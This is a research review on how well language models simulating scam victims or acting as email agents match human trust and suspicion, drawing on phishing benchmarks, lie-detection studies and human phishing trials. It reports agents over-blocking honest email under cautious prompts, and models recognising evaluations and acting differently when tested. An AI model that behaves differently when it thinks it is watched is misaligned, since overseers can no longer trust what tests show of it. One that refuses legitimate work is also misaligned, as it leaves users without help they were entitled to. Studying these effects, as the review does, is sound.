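Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 let through almost the same share of phishing, but Haiku was much worse at telling phishing from honest email and made up for this by blocking most of both. In a test without honest emails, the two models would look equally good at resisting phishing. Gemini 3 Flash let through seven times as much phishing as GPT-5.2, mainly because it had a higher threshold for blocking an email.

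Litvak proposes that models have different dispositions when following the same instructions, partly because of safety training, and that some amplify any hint of caution. This fits well with an experiment that started from a prompt telling agents to trust an email if the sender's web domain matched the domain in its links. When Litvak also allowed agents to block such an email if something else looked wrong, the share of legitimate email blocked rose by 2.6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 65 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

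The experiment shows that models differ greatly in how they respond to a mild warning. It doesn't show that safety training causes the difference, because these models come from different companies and differ in size, training data and how literally they follow instructions.

Another test suggests that much of such agents' apparent resistance is reluctance to act. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) paired each phishing scenario with an honest one that had the same service and wording but used the genuine web address. In one setting, the user asked the agent to log in to a site. In the other, the agent sorted an inbox and had to decide for itself whether to log in. When sorting the inbox, all seven models leaked less information but also failed more of the honest tasks.

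That looks like a lower threshold, but Ahmed and colleagues count any honest task that ends without a submitted form as a refusal. Some agents may not have realised that the email called for a login. By contrast, when the user had asked for the login, giving agents a list of trusted addresses and instructions for checking them reduced both leaks and refusals for most models, which means those agents gained a higher *d* and did not only become more suspicious.

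Unlike Margaret, assistants are handling someone else's passwords, which gives them another reason to be cautious. Their high false alarm rates show that safety-trained models can treat legitimate requests as suspicious, but not how the same models would behave when playing Margaret.

### How far a prompt can move the threshold

Safety training may play a part, but a model's level of suspicion also depends on its system prompt. In Litvak's test, GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of phishing emails with a security-first prompt, and 97% of the same emails with an efficiency-first prompt that made it an executive assistant concerned mainly with avoiding delays. With the security-first prompt, it also blocked about 83% of honest emails. GPT-4o-mini is an old model and had the widest range of the eleven tested, but the average share of phishing let through also rose, from 7% with the security-first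 prompt to 55% with the efficiency-first one.

Litvak also checked whether the system prompt mattered more than the instruction accompanying each email. With neutral wording in both places, Gemini 3 Flash caught 52.8% of phishing. A security-focused instruction alone raised this to 67.4%, and a security-focused system prompt alone raised it to 98.5%. Using both gave 85.7%, less than the system prompt alone, so the effects are not additive.

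Researchers usually put the target's persona in the system prompt, so a single line describing the target as careful or busy could change the measured success rate more than the choice of scam does.

Li and colleagues tried to make simulated people less idealised by prompting for bounded rationality, the idea that people decide with limited attention and settle for what seems good enough. The prompt told the model to make quick judgements, value convenience and weigh everyday pros and cons. It raised behaviour scores by an average of 3.05 points across four models. For a simulation that already showed the right effect, that gain means a ratio about a third larger. Scores rose by 5.2 points for personas with a general life story but did not rise for those written for the situation.

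Simulated people can get a better score and still become less trusting. In one test, they chose whether to admit to shoplifting in a questionnaire. The prompt made their reasoning sound more human, and the number who mentioned benefits rose from 13 to 61 out of 100. But they also became more guarded, and the number who withheld the admission rose from 79 to 90.

The prompt could also cause the opposite error in a scam simulation by making the victim too trusting. It describes going along with a request as normal if the request feels clear, familiar and low-effort. Scammers try to make their requests feel that way, so a researcher who used the prompt might in effect be instructing the victim to comply.

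Models seem to be less suspicious when they play a person than when they act as an assistant. *Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models in both roles on fake job offers, phishing, romance scams and other frauds. As assistants, the models gave advice; in role-play, they took on a persona based on the likely victim and said what they would do. They identified and rejected a far smaller share of the frauds in role-play.

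The drop suggests that much of the models' caution comes from the assistant's job of protecting a user, and that a persona can displace it. This fits the finding in the previous section that models resist persuasion less when they play the listener than when they judge an exchange from outside.

But the scoring may exaggerate the difference. When a model asked for more details, Yang and colleagues sent it a more convincing version of the scam, then one with more urgency, then one with an emotional appeal. They counted a model as having failed if it kept asking questions through all four rounds without identifying the fraud, even if it never agreed to anything. A model playing an ordinary person might well ask more questions than one acting as an adviser. *Fraud-R1* also has no success rates for human targets, so even the less guarded role-players could be more suspicious than people.

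### Familiarity with known scams

A model may play a target as suspicious of a scam because that scam appeared so often in its training data. This is close to hyper-accuracy, in which a model playing an ordinary adult correctly gives the melting point of aluminium. A model playing Margaret may likewise respond as if she knows that banks don't ask for passcodes, because the persona prompt specifies her job and age but doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

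Results from email agents support part of this explanation. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested six recent agents on phishing emails from public collections. Most of the emails were about twenty years old, and the agents caught every one and complied with none. The researchers then had a language model revise a set of instructions for writing phishing emails, one small edit at a time. After each edit, a second model wrote emails from the new instructions, and the edit was kept only if those emails passed a realism check and worked better on the agent.

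The agents' vulnerability score combines missed phishing, compliance and classification errors, and runs from 0 (safest) to 1. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 0.12 with unoptimised synthetic emails and 0.95 with emails adapted to it. Kimi-K2.5, Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4 also became considerably more vulnerable, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly changed.

We expect some increase from selecting the attacks that work best on a particular target, as the second section showed. But some agents that weren't used for the selection were also vulnerable. Tan and colleagues wrote general instructions based on what had worked, and tested the resulting phishing on nine other agents. Four caught less than 10% of it and complied with more than 45%.

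The phishing emails that agents missed often looked like the next step in work already under way. In one, a supposed colleague thanked the recipient for some test results, mentioned a meeting on Thursday and asked for an access token to finish setting up a connection. Kimi-K2.5 missed the fraud and complied. Across 180 phishing emails, agents missed more of those that appealed to an existing commitment than of those that invoked authority or urgency.

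These correlations are weak, but a small experiment gave consistent results. With the general instructions, GPT-5.4 caught 25% of the phishing emails and complied with 17%. When the researchers replaced the appeals to commitment with authority and urgency, it caught them all and complied with none. Gemini 3.5 Flash's detection rate rose from 67% to 100%. Judging by the percentages, each condition had only about a dozen phishing emails, so the exact figures are uncertain.

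Daniel's call to Margaret relies on authority and urgency, so a target that reacted to those cues as these agents did would rarely give him the code. It might still send a password to a polite colleague who seemed to be finishing a routine task.

Familiarity may not have caused the perfect results on old phishing. The models may well have seen these collections in training, but Tan and colleagues did not test whether that made a difference. The emails may be so crude that most people would catch them too, but no people took the test for comparison. The test also counted ignoring, archiving or unsubscribing from a phishing email as catching it, and an agent can ignore a twenty-year-old mass mailing without recognising any fraud.

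Litvak's study comes closer to showing how reliance on a known pattern causes errors, because Litvak chose the pattern. One prompt told agents to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain in the links, since the two rarely match in ordinary phishing. Agents with this prompt caught 84.6% of ordinary phishing on average, but only 43.1% of 73 emails in which the attacker had made the domains match. With a minimal prompt, they caught 54.9% of the ordinary phishing and 81.2% of the 73 emails.

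The domain rule also caused false alarms. GPT-4o-mini blocked 3.8% of the main set of honest emails, nearly all of which had matching domains, but 72% of 100 honest emails whose domains differed, for example because a colleague had shared a document. Grok 4.1 blocked 1.1% and 89%, respectively. Relying on this one pattern made the agents too trusting of phishing emails with matching domains and too suspicious of honest emails without them. This effect came from an instruction, so extending the finding to patterns learned in training is an inference.

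If they do, a test with one simulated target can underestimate how often common scams succeed and overestimate how often new ones do. Suppose a person has a *k* of 1, and *d* is 1.5 for a common scam and 1 for a new one. The common scam works 31% of the time and the new one 50%. Suppose the simulated target is more trusting, with a *k* of 2, but recognizes the common scam so well that its *d* is 4, while the new scam's *d* is still 1. The common scam then works only 2% of the time and the new one 84%. In a test with equal numbers of both, the average is 40% for the person and 43% for the target, so comparing the averages would miss both large errors.

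Familiarity alone would make the simulated target seem harder to fool than a real person only with the common scam. For the test to overestimate the new scam's success, the target must also be too trusting when it sees no familiar warning sign, perhaps because of the agreeableness discussed in the previous section. This may have happened with Miao and colleagues' simulated employees, who caught fake login emails from a single attacker but missed many requests for information.

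A benign control can detect suspicion tied to a familiar pattern only if it contains that pattern. For Daniel's call, the control could be an honest call in which the bank tells Margaret to expect a code and not to read it out to anyone.

### Recognising the test

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for distinguishing three possible components of evaluation awareness: the model recognises that it is in a test, states this in its reasoning, and changes its behaviour as a result.

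Current models can often recognise tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, describe this as common among the most capable models and offer a tool for measuring it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for recognition inside six models by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones using each model's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe scored a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time in every model, where guessing would give 50%. The models therefore represent the two kinds of prompt differently, but this might be because test prompts are written in a distinctive style rather than because the models recognise a test.

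Models mention tests much less often in their reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), a study of how models respond to hints about preferred answers, 11 of the 15 models mentioned being tested in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition. The average was 2.7% when the hints came in the user's message and 0.9% when they came from a software tool. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks, found that models mentioned being tested extremely rarely, but considered it likely that they sometimes notice a test without saying so.

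Neither of these rates comes from a model playing a scam victim, and the rate could be quite different there. The persona prompt already makes it clear to a victim model that its situation is invented, but the model may or may not also infer that someone is testing its safety. *EvalDetectBench* works with any test built in Inspect, including the con-artist game *Make Me Pay*, so researchers could measure how easily models recognise that game as a test. They would still need to find out whether recognising it changes how the victim model behaves.

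Scam simulations can contain strong clues to the fraud. Yang and colleagues had a model write fraudulent messages for *Fraud-R1*. Some included a note that they simulated fraud for training purposes, and others had placeholders such as "[Your University Name]". The researchers removed the notes and filled in the placeholders so that models couldn't detect fraud from these signs alone. A target could likewise conclude from the placeholders in Yuan and colleagues' persona prompt that the conversation is a fraud exercise, even if the scammer is convincing.

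The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Abdelnabi and Salem found that altering models' internal signals of being in a test changed how safely they behaved, but the size and even the direction of the change depended on the model. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made a similar change in openly available models and found little or no effect on their answers.

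These results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different models, behaviours and methods. A thought inserted into a model's reasoning may also influence it less than unstated recognition that the model reached itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. This shows that recognition can control behaviour in a model trained that way, but not how often it does so in ordinary models. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

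If a model playing the victim recognizes that the scenario is artificial, the success rate could go up or down. A model that treats the scenario as its developers' test of whether it helps with fraud may refuse, since refusing is usually the safe answer. It also has reason to expect fraud, as people do when they know they are in a phishing study. But a model that treats the scenario as fiction may hand over the code because nobody can lose any money, or because it assumes that the story needs a victim. Some of Squire's simulated buyers paid after treating a genuine scam warning as a trick to make them abandon their persona.

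Suppose an attack would succeed 30% of the time if no target recognised the test. If 5% of targets recognise it, which is roughly the rate at which models say they do, the success rate would fall to 28.5% if all of them refuse or rise to 33.5% if all of them comply, so the estimate would hardly change. If half the targets recognise the test without saying so, the success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 65%, depending on how many of them comply.

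A researcher could test for this by running the same scam in two versions, one with the placeholders and other artificial details and one with realistic names and numbers instead. If the success rate changes, the target was responding to those details as well as to the scam. If it doesn't, the details probably had little effect, but the target may have recognised both versions as tests.

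## Lie-detection experiments with models and people

In a lie-detection experiment, a judge reads or watches a statement and decides whether the speaker is lying. Psychologists have run these experiments with people for decades, so researchers can compare language models' judgments with human results. Some comparisons found models far more trusting than people, while others found them far more suspicious.

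*Truth bias* is a tendency to believe statements whether or not they are true, and *lie bias* is a tendency to disbelieve them. Researchers usually measure both by the share of all statements that the judge calls true. If half the statements are lies, a share above 50% indicates truth bias and a share below 50% indicates lie bias. A truth-biased judge has a high *k*. The share of truths a judge believes gives *k*, and the share of lies it catches then gives *d*.

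*Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo of more than 200 studies, in which people recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Those figures give a *k* of about 0.3 and a *d* of about 0.2. People are much better at detecting phishing emails, where *d* is about 1, presumably because the emails contain clues, such as an odd web address, that a spoken lie about a friend lacks.

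### Two opposite results

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and models. People called 59% to 64% of the messages true, while the models called 67% to 99% true. People were right 50% to 53% of the time, close to chance.

The range for the models comes mainly from the prompts. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) lists the averages for the three models in that study (GPT-3.5, a version of GPT-4 and Google's Bard). The last two columns convert these averages to *k* and *d*.

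| Prompt | Truths believed | Lies caught | *k* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks if the writer was lying or telling the truth | 99.8% | 1.1% | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Adds that the text might be deceptive | 98.8% | 4.5% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| States that half the texts are deceptive | 78.0% | 44.7% | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The models caught about 40 times as many lies with the last prompt as with the first because their threshold for calling a text deceptive had dropped by two units. They were hardly any better at telling lies from truths. The values in the first two rows are rough because the models called so few texts deceptive.

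Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, found the opposite error. They ran 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. The most striking result came from just one study, in which the model caught 85.8% of lies but recognised only 19.5% of truths, according to Higley (2025) in *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*, a university news report on the research. Cohen, in *Can AI detect when a person is lying*, attributes these figures to a short interrogation.

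In that study, the model caught 85.8% of lies but also labeled 80.5% of honest speakers as liars. These rates give a *k* of about −0.86 and a *d* of only about 0.2, so the model was very suspicious and had almost no ability to tell lies from truths. People in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis had about the same *d*. The comparison is loose because the recordings differ, but it suggests that the model differed from people mainly in its threshold, which was about 1.1 units lower.

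The same model became trusting when people talked about their friends, calling 71.7% of statements true and judging 57.7% correctly. If half of those statements were lies, it believed about 79% of the truths and caught about 36% of the lies, which gives a *k* of about 0.8 and a *d* of about 0.5. Changing the setting therefore moved its threshold by about 1.7 units.

The proportion of liars also had a large effect on accuracy. According to Cohen, the model was right 42.7% of the time in interviews averaging just over two minutes. With a realistic mix, in which lies were rare, its accuracy fell to 15.9%, whereas people judge these interviews correctly more than 70% of the time. Cohen suggests that the model is less accurate when dishonesty is harder to spot.

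A suspicious judge becomes less accurate when fewer speakers lie, even if its behaviour stays the same. A judge that catches 85.8% of lies and believes 19.5% of truths is right 53% of the time when half the speakers lie, but only 23% of the time when 5% do. If a simulated victim were this suspicious and its callers were as honest as most people's, most of the callers it turned away would be honest.

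Markowitz and Levine also varied the persona, for example telling the model to judge as an FBI analyst or a first-year college student. Cohen writes that this changed how trusting the model was, but Markowitz and Levine later wrote that the personas made no meaningful difference to accuracy or bias. If so, giving a simulated victim an occupation may not give it the level of trust typical of people in that occupation. Litvak's prompts for email agents did move the threshold a long way, and they told the agents what to prioritise.

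### Why the error changes direction

The trusting models and the suspicious one came from different years and companies, and they judged different material. A later study separates some of these factors by having the same models judge several kinds of statement with the same prompts.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 700 statements from five published collections: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony, and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating at a trivia game. Each prompt explained the principles of one of seven theories of deception. In half the runs, the models also received passages from the academic literature on that theory, but their accuracy was almost unchanged (54.5%, versus 54.6% without the passages).

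For four of the theories, the table shows results without the passages. The denials come from the interviews that included only the students' side of the conversation.

| Theory in the prompt | Hotel reviews called true | *k* | *d* | Cheating denials called true | *k* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-default theory: people are mostly honest | 98% | 2.8 | 1.0 | 84% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Ekman's leakage approach: liars let hidden emotions show | 83% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 25% | −0.7 | 0.0 |
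| Verifiability approach: honest people give details that others could check | 57% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 24% | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Details and complications: honest accounts are richer | 50% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 52% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With the prompt based on Ekman's approach, the models called 83% of hotel reviews true but only 25% of the denials, although 94 of the 112 students were telling the truth. They also called 66% of opinions about friends true but only 40% of court testimony. These results resemble the reversal in the Gemini studies, so the material being judged probably explains much of the difference between the trusting models of 2024 and the suspicious one of 2025.

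Denials of wrongdoing seem to make models especially suspicious, which the preprint of the Gemini paper calls a guilt bias. Perhaps the models were trained on many stories in which a person questioned about cheating turns out to be guilty, but these studies did not test that explanation. The pattern also depends on the prompt. When prompted to look for details and complications, the models judged about half of the reviews and about half of the denials to be true.

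The choice of theory also mainly changed the threshold. For hotel reviews, *d* was between 0.9 and 1.3 under all seven theories, while *k* ranged from 0.6 to 2.8. Accuracy varied from 52% to 72%, largely because some thresholds were so high that the models believed most of the fake reviews. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule to fall back on when they lacked useful evidence, rather than better evidence.

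Across all seven theories and five collections, the models called 58.3% of statements true, close to the 57% for people in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis. But every prompt contained a theory, and the share called true ranged from 32% with the verifiability approach to 88% with truth-default theory. The average therefore depends on which theories the researchers chose, and it doesn't show that newer models are as trusting as people.

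Models also differ when the material and the prompt are the same. Barkett and colleagues gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, with each of the three prompts from the earlier study. With the neutral prompt, OpenAI's o3 called 57.5% of the reviews true and its GPT-4.1 called 94.5% true. Converting their results gives a *d* of about 0.9 for o3 and 1.0 for GPT-4.1, so the two were about equally good at telling real reviews from fake. But GPT-4.1 was right only 54.5% of the time, compared with 67% for o3, because its threshold for calling a review fake was much higher (2.3 versus 0.7).

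The study paired reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, with ordinary models from the same company. On average, the three reasoning models called 59.3% of the reviews true, compared with 71.0% for the ordinary ones. Barkett and colleagues suggest that the extra steps interrupt a tendency to believe by default. However, DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, called more reviews true (78.7%) than its ordinary model, V3 (55.3%). The paired models also differ in other ways, so three pairs can't establish the effect of reasoning.

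Mentioning possible deception in the prompt affected some models much more than others. When the prompt mentioned that a review might be deceptive, the share of reviews that Claude 3.7 Sonnet called true fell from 66.5% to 29%, turning a truth bias into a lie bias. GPT-4.1's share barely changed, from 94.5% to 93%. If simulated victims respond the same way, a persona prompt that says the caller "claims to be" from the bank could make one model far more suspicious and have little effect on another.

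Barkett and colleagues interpret the strong truth bias of models such as GPT-4.1 as sycophancy. The evidence for this is weak, because the prompts expressed no opinion about the reviews for the model to agree with. The models may also have seen these reviews in training, since the collection has been public since 2011. Barkett and colleagues consider the effect of such exposure negligible but did not measure it. If there is an effect, the *d* of about 1 for hotel reviews is too high.

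### Suspicion without a question

All the figures so far come from judges who were asked whether a statement was a lie. Real scam targets are seldom asked this, so they usually have to think of the question themselves.

According to truth-default theory, people assume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious. Markowitz and Hancock found that GPT-4 similarly did not suspect deception when nobody asked it to judge honesty. Asking a model whether a speaker is lying hints at deception and may make the model more suspicious. A model that calls most speakers liars when asked may therefore be fairly trusting when it only has to reply to a caller.

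GPT-4 is an old model, and newer models sometimes identify a scam without being asked. Many of Yuan and colleagues' simulated victims did so, though the hints of fraud in their persona prompt may have helped.

The distrust of denials could also affect a conversation. Daniel's opening is an ordinary claim, which a model may accept as readily as a hotel review. But if Margaret asks how she can know he is from the bank, he has to deny being a fraudster. A simulated Margaret may then be too trusting at first and too suspicious after questioning him. Sycophancy could instead make her drop her suspicion when he contradicts her. These experiments can't show which tendency is stronger, because the judge never talks to the speaker.

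### From judging to paying

Judging a statement is different from deciding whether to pay, because a person who wrongly pays can lose their savings and a judge in an experiment loses nothing by being wrong. Someone who thinks an investment offer is 70% likely to be honest would call it honest in an experiment, but might refuse to invest because of the 30% chance of losing everything. The experiments also allow only two answers, whereas a real target can stall, ask a relative or call the bank.

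Scammers want something from their targets, and their requests provide a clue that most of these statements lack. A hotel review doesn't ask its reader for a security code or tell them to keep the conversation secret. A judge with a *d* of 0.2 for spoken lies may therefore do much better with scams, and its *d* on one task is a poor guide to its *d* on the other.

The thresholds can't safely be applied to simulated victims either. For a scam with a *d* of 1, the *k* of −0.86 from the Gemini interrogation would imply a success rate of 3%, and the *k* of 2.8 from the neutral prompt in 2024 would imply 96%. Both models were judging from outside when researchers measured these thresholds, and models tend to resist persuasion more in that position than in the listener's role. A model's *k* in a lie-detection experiment may therefore be lower than its *k* as a simulated victim.

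## Phishing and scam trials with human targets

Researchers can tell whether a simulated target is too trusting or too suspicious only if they know how often people fall for the same attack. In four recent trials, success rates with people ranged from about 4% to 56%. The rates depend on the attack, the people who received it and what the researchers counted as success, so the same simulated target can look too trusting compared with one trial and too suspicious compared with another.

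### The trials and their results

In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent one email each to 101 people recruited around universities with a $5 gift card or donation. The researchers told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, but not that the emails would be phishing or that their clicks would be tracked. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first group got an adapted spam message about a paid workshop. The second got an email about a research project that the researchers had written for the whole group. The third and fourth got individual emails from an AI system that had searched the web for information about each person, and the researchers corrected the system's work for the fourth group where they saw a need.

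Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a much larger trial at a German university, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026). They targeted 7,741 employees and found public information about 4,010 of them. Most of these 4,010 received personalised emails written by small open language models, and 100 received emails written by a senior researcher, who spent seven minutes on each person. The remaining employees got a generic email, either a fake password reset or a survey invitation.

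*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Each received one simulated phishing email, which security staff had rated as easy, medium or hard to recognise.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) reports the fourth trial, which studied romance-baiting. In this scam, scammers build an emotional bond with the victim over weeks or months, then steer them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners. They believed both were people, but one was a language model. The researchers compared how much participants trusted each partner and how often they did what the partner asked.

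| Trial | Attack | Success means | Success rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Adapted spam | Click | 12% | 4–29% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Written by the researchers | Click | 54% | 35–72% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Written by AI | Click | 54% | 35–71% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Written by AI, corrected by people | Click | 56% | 37–73% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Generic | Click | 3.9% | 3–5% |
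| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised by AI | Click | 10.4% | 9–11% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised by a researcher | Click | 24% | 17–34% |
| Rozema and Davis | Easy to recognise | Click | 7.0% | 6–8% |
| Rozema and Davis | Medium | Click | 8.7% | 8–10% |
| Rozema and Davis | Hard to recognise | Click | 15.0% | 14–16% |
| Gressel and colleagues | A week of messages from a person | Doing what the partner asks | 18% | 7–39% |
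| Gressel and colleagues | A week of messages from an AI | Doing what the partner asks | 46% | 27–65% |

The intervals show how far chance alone could have moved each rate. In the first trial, 14 of 26 people clicked on AI-written emails, a rate of 54%. The standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 26), or about 10 percentage points, and two standard errors either way gives a range of about 34% to 73%. The table uses Wilson's method, which suits small groups better and gives 35% to 71%. Simulated targets that clicked on 40% or 70% of these emails would both be consistent with this result.

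The romance-baiting trial was also small. If all 22 participants received a request from both partners, about ten complied with the AI and four with the person. Higher compliance with the AI is plausible, since participants also reported significantly more trust in it, but a difference of about six people is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The trial also covered only the trust-building part of the scam, so the 46% compliance rate with the AI is not an estimate of how many people would have invested money.

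### How much personalisation adds

Czybik and colleagues write that personalisation by a language model "almost triples" the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a later summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of them work, gives a factor of 2.4, though "three times as effective" also appears in its introduction.

The two figures probably use different baselines, though neither text explains its ratio. The paper's exact ratio is 2.74, which matches the click rate for all personalised emails, including the researcher's, divided by the rate for all generic ones (10.8% and 3.9%). The 2.4 matches the rate for AI-personalised emails divided by the rate for the generic email that people wrote (10.0% and 4.1%). The 10.0% is the paper's own figure and is a share of emails sent. The paper's other rates are shares of emails delivered, which would make it 10.4%. Both ratios correspond to six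 or seven extra clicks per 100 emails.

Both ratios probably overstate the effect of personalisation, because they compare different groups of people. Every personalised email went to someone with public information online, while 85% of the delivered generic emails went to employees without any. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have public information. These employees clicked on 32 of the 547 delivered emails, or 5.9%. The click rate for the AI-personalised emails was only about 1.8 times as high, with a rough 95% interval of 1.2 to 2.5.

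More information about the target didn't make the emails more effective either. The click rate was 12.7% for employees with the least public information, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that the language models paraphrased long profiles more loosely, so fewer concrete details reached the final email. People with a large public profile may also be warier of strangers, although they clicked on generic emails nearly as often as the others.

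A realistic simulated target should therefore fall for personalised emails only modestly more often than generic ones. A target that falls for three times as many personalised emails would match this trial's headline result but not its fairest comparison.

### Easy lures, hard lures and no reaction at all

Employees in Rozema and Davis's trial clicked on hard lures about twice as often as on easy ones. In the signal detection model from the second section, that corresponds to a difference in *d* of about 0.4 if the threshold stays the same. The difference between spam and AI-written emails in Heiding and colleagues' trial corresponds to about 1.3, but that figure is very rough because the groups were small.

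The difficulty ratings are less informative than they look. The security staff used the Phish Scale, a method from the American standards agency NIST that combines the number of visible warning signs with how well the email fits the recipient's work. They rated an email with a spreadsheet attached as easy and one with a Word document attached as hard, although both had the same scores on both dimensions. Some lures clearly drew more clicks than others, but a researcher could not reliably have predicted a new lure's click rate from its scores. The company also ruled out very distressing lures, such as family emergencies, so the trial provides no evidence about those.

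Security training made almost no difference to click rates. Employees who had completed it shortly before the test clicked on 10.5% of the emails, compared with 9.8% for a small group who had not. A persona prompt that mentions recent security training should therefore hardly change a simulated target's click rate. If the model treats the training as a rule to follow, as simulated victims seem to do with personality traits, the simulated target will be more careful than these employees were.

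About 10% of employees clicked and about 10% reported the email, so at least 80% did nothing that the researchers could observe. Some presumably recognised the fraud and deleted the email, while others were busy or uninterested, or never opened it. A click rate counts all of these cases as failed attacks. A simulated target reads every message, and its instructions usually require a response. If only half of the employees at the German university read their personalised email, the 10.4% who clicked would be about 21% of those who read it.

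Some clicks may have come from security software, which Rozema and Davis note sometimes opens links automatically to check them. This would make the measured click rate too high, and the error could matter a good deal when the true rate is only a few per cent.

### Similar attacks, different people

AI-written personal emails drew clicks from 54% of people in one university trial and 10% in the other. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since the intervals are far apart.

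Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of its time, while Czybik and colleagues used much smaller models that they could run on their own hardware. But human-written emails also did much better in Heiding and colleagues' trial (54% against 24%), so weaker models are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Differences between the recipients probably matter too. Heiding and colleagues' participants had signed up to receive emails based on information about them, so a message from a stranger that mentioned their research was roughly what they expected. The employees at the German university had not volunteered, had regular phishing training and knew that a test was coming. Some may also have been on holiday or left the university. A persona prompt can describe a person's job and age, but it would also have to include what kind of email that person expects at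 the time.

Click rates also change over time within one institution. In two phishing tests in 2024, 5.3% of the German university's academic staff and 7.0% of its other staff clicked on fake password emails. In the later trial, 4.1% clicked on a similar email. Czybik and colleagues suggest that employees may have got better at recognising such emails, but say that holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the drop. An attack success rate measured on people several years ago may therefore be a poor standard for a simulated target today, even for the same population.

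In Gressel and colleagues' trial, the same people complied 18% of the time with a human partner and 46% of the time with an AI partner. A researcher who describes the target perfectly can therefore still get the wrong success rate by comparing a simulation that uses an AI attacker with records of human scammers.

### People who know about the test

The three email trials differed in how much people knew about the test. Heiding and colleagues hid the purpose of their study. The employees in Rozema and Davis's trial had learned when they joined the company that it runs simulated phishing, but they did not know when an email would come. The university's administration and staff council required Czybik and colleagues to announce their test. One week before the first phishing emails, all employees received a message with a link to training materials and instructions to delete anything suspicious.

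Czybik and colleagues conclude that their click rates are probably too low, because people in a field experiment by Baillon and colleagues clicked more often if they had received no warning. The size of the effect is uncertain. If warnings wear off, as the *SCRIPTMIND* experiment suggested, a warning given at least a week before the phishing arrived may have made little difference.

The effect is probably stronger in a test where people have to judge each message, as in *NEST-Phish* and the Mailfrontier survey. Odd details in a legitimate email might put off an ordinary reader too, but someone looking for fraud will notice more of them.

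Yet an open test doesn't always produce a lower click rate than a hidden one. The participants in *Gone phishin'* knew they were judging phishing and still chose to click on about a quarter of the phishing links, compared with 7% to 15% at the financial technology company. The emails were different, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But an open test could produce more clicks because participants have to read every email, including those they would have ignored at work. This gives each attack more chances to succeed, even though knowing about the test makes participants more suspicious.

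A simulated target is usually in the same position as a test participant. It reads everything, and its prompt may hint at fraud. The gap between its click rate and that of employees at work therefore reflects differences in both attention and suspicion, whose effects can partly cancel out.

### Clicks, logins and payments

In most phishing attacks, the victim still has to enter a password, open a file or send money after clicking. The three email trials measured nothing after the click, while Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz's older auction-site experiment counted logins and found a success rate of 11%.

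To estimate the profits of phishing, Heiding and colleagues needed to know how many clicks lead to a loss. They found no credible figures in the research literature, so they borrowed conversion rates from marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. At these rates, AI-written emails that 54% of recipients click on would earn money from 0.3% to 4.3% of recipients. The true share could lie outside this range, since people who fall for the email may also be easier to deceive at the next step, or may notice the fraud once they see the fake page. Even so, the success rate of the same emails could be 54% or a few per cent, depending on whether we count clicks or losses.

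The success rate also depends on which group of people it is measured over. Former workers at scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that they contact people in large numbers, ask early on about jobs, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems unpromising. Suppose 1,000 people receive the first message, 50 are still talking after a month when they are asked for money, and 10 of these invest. The success rate is 1% of the people contacted and 20% of those asked for money. A simulated victim that answers every message is much more like the 50 than the original 1,000, so 20% would be the fairer comparison.

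### Setting human rates beside simulated ones

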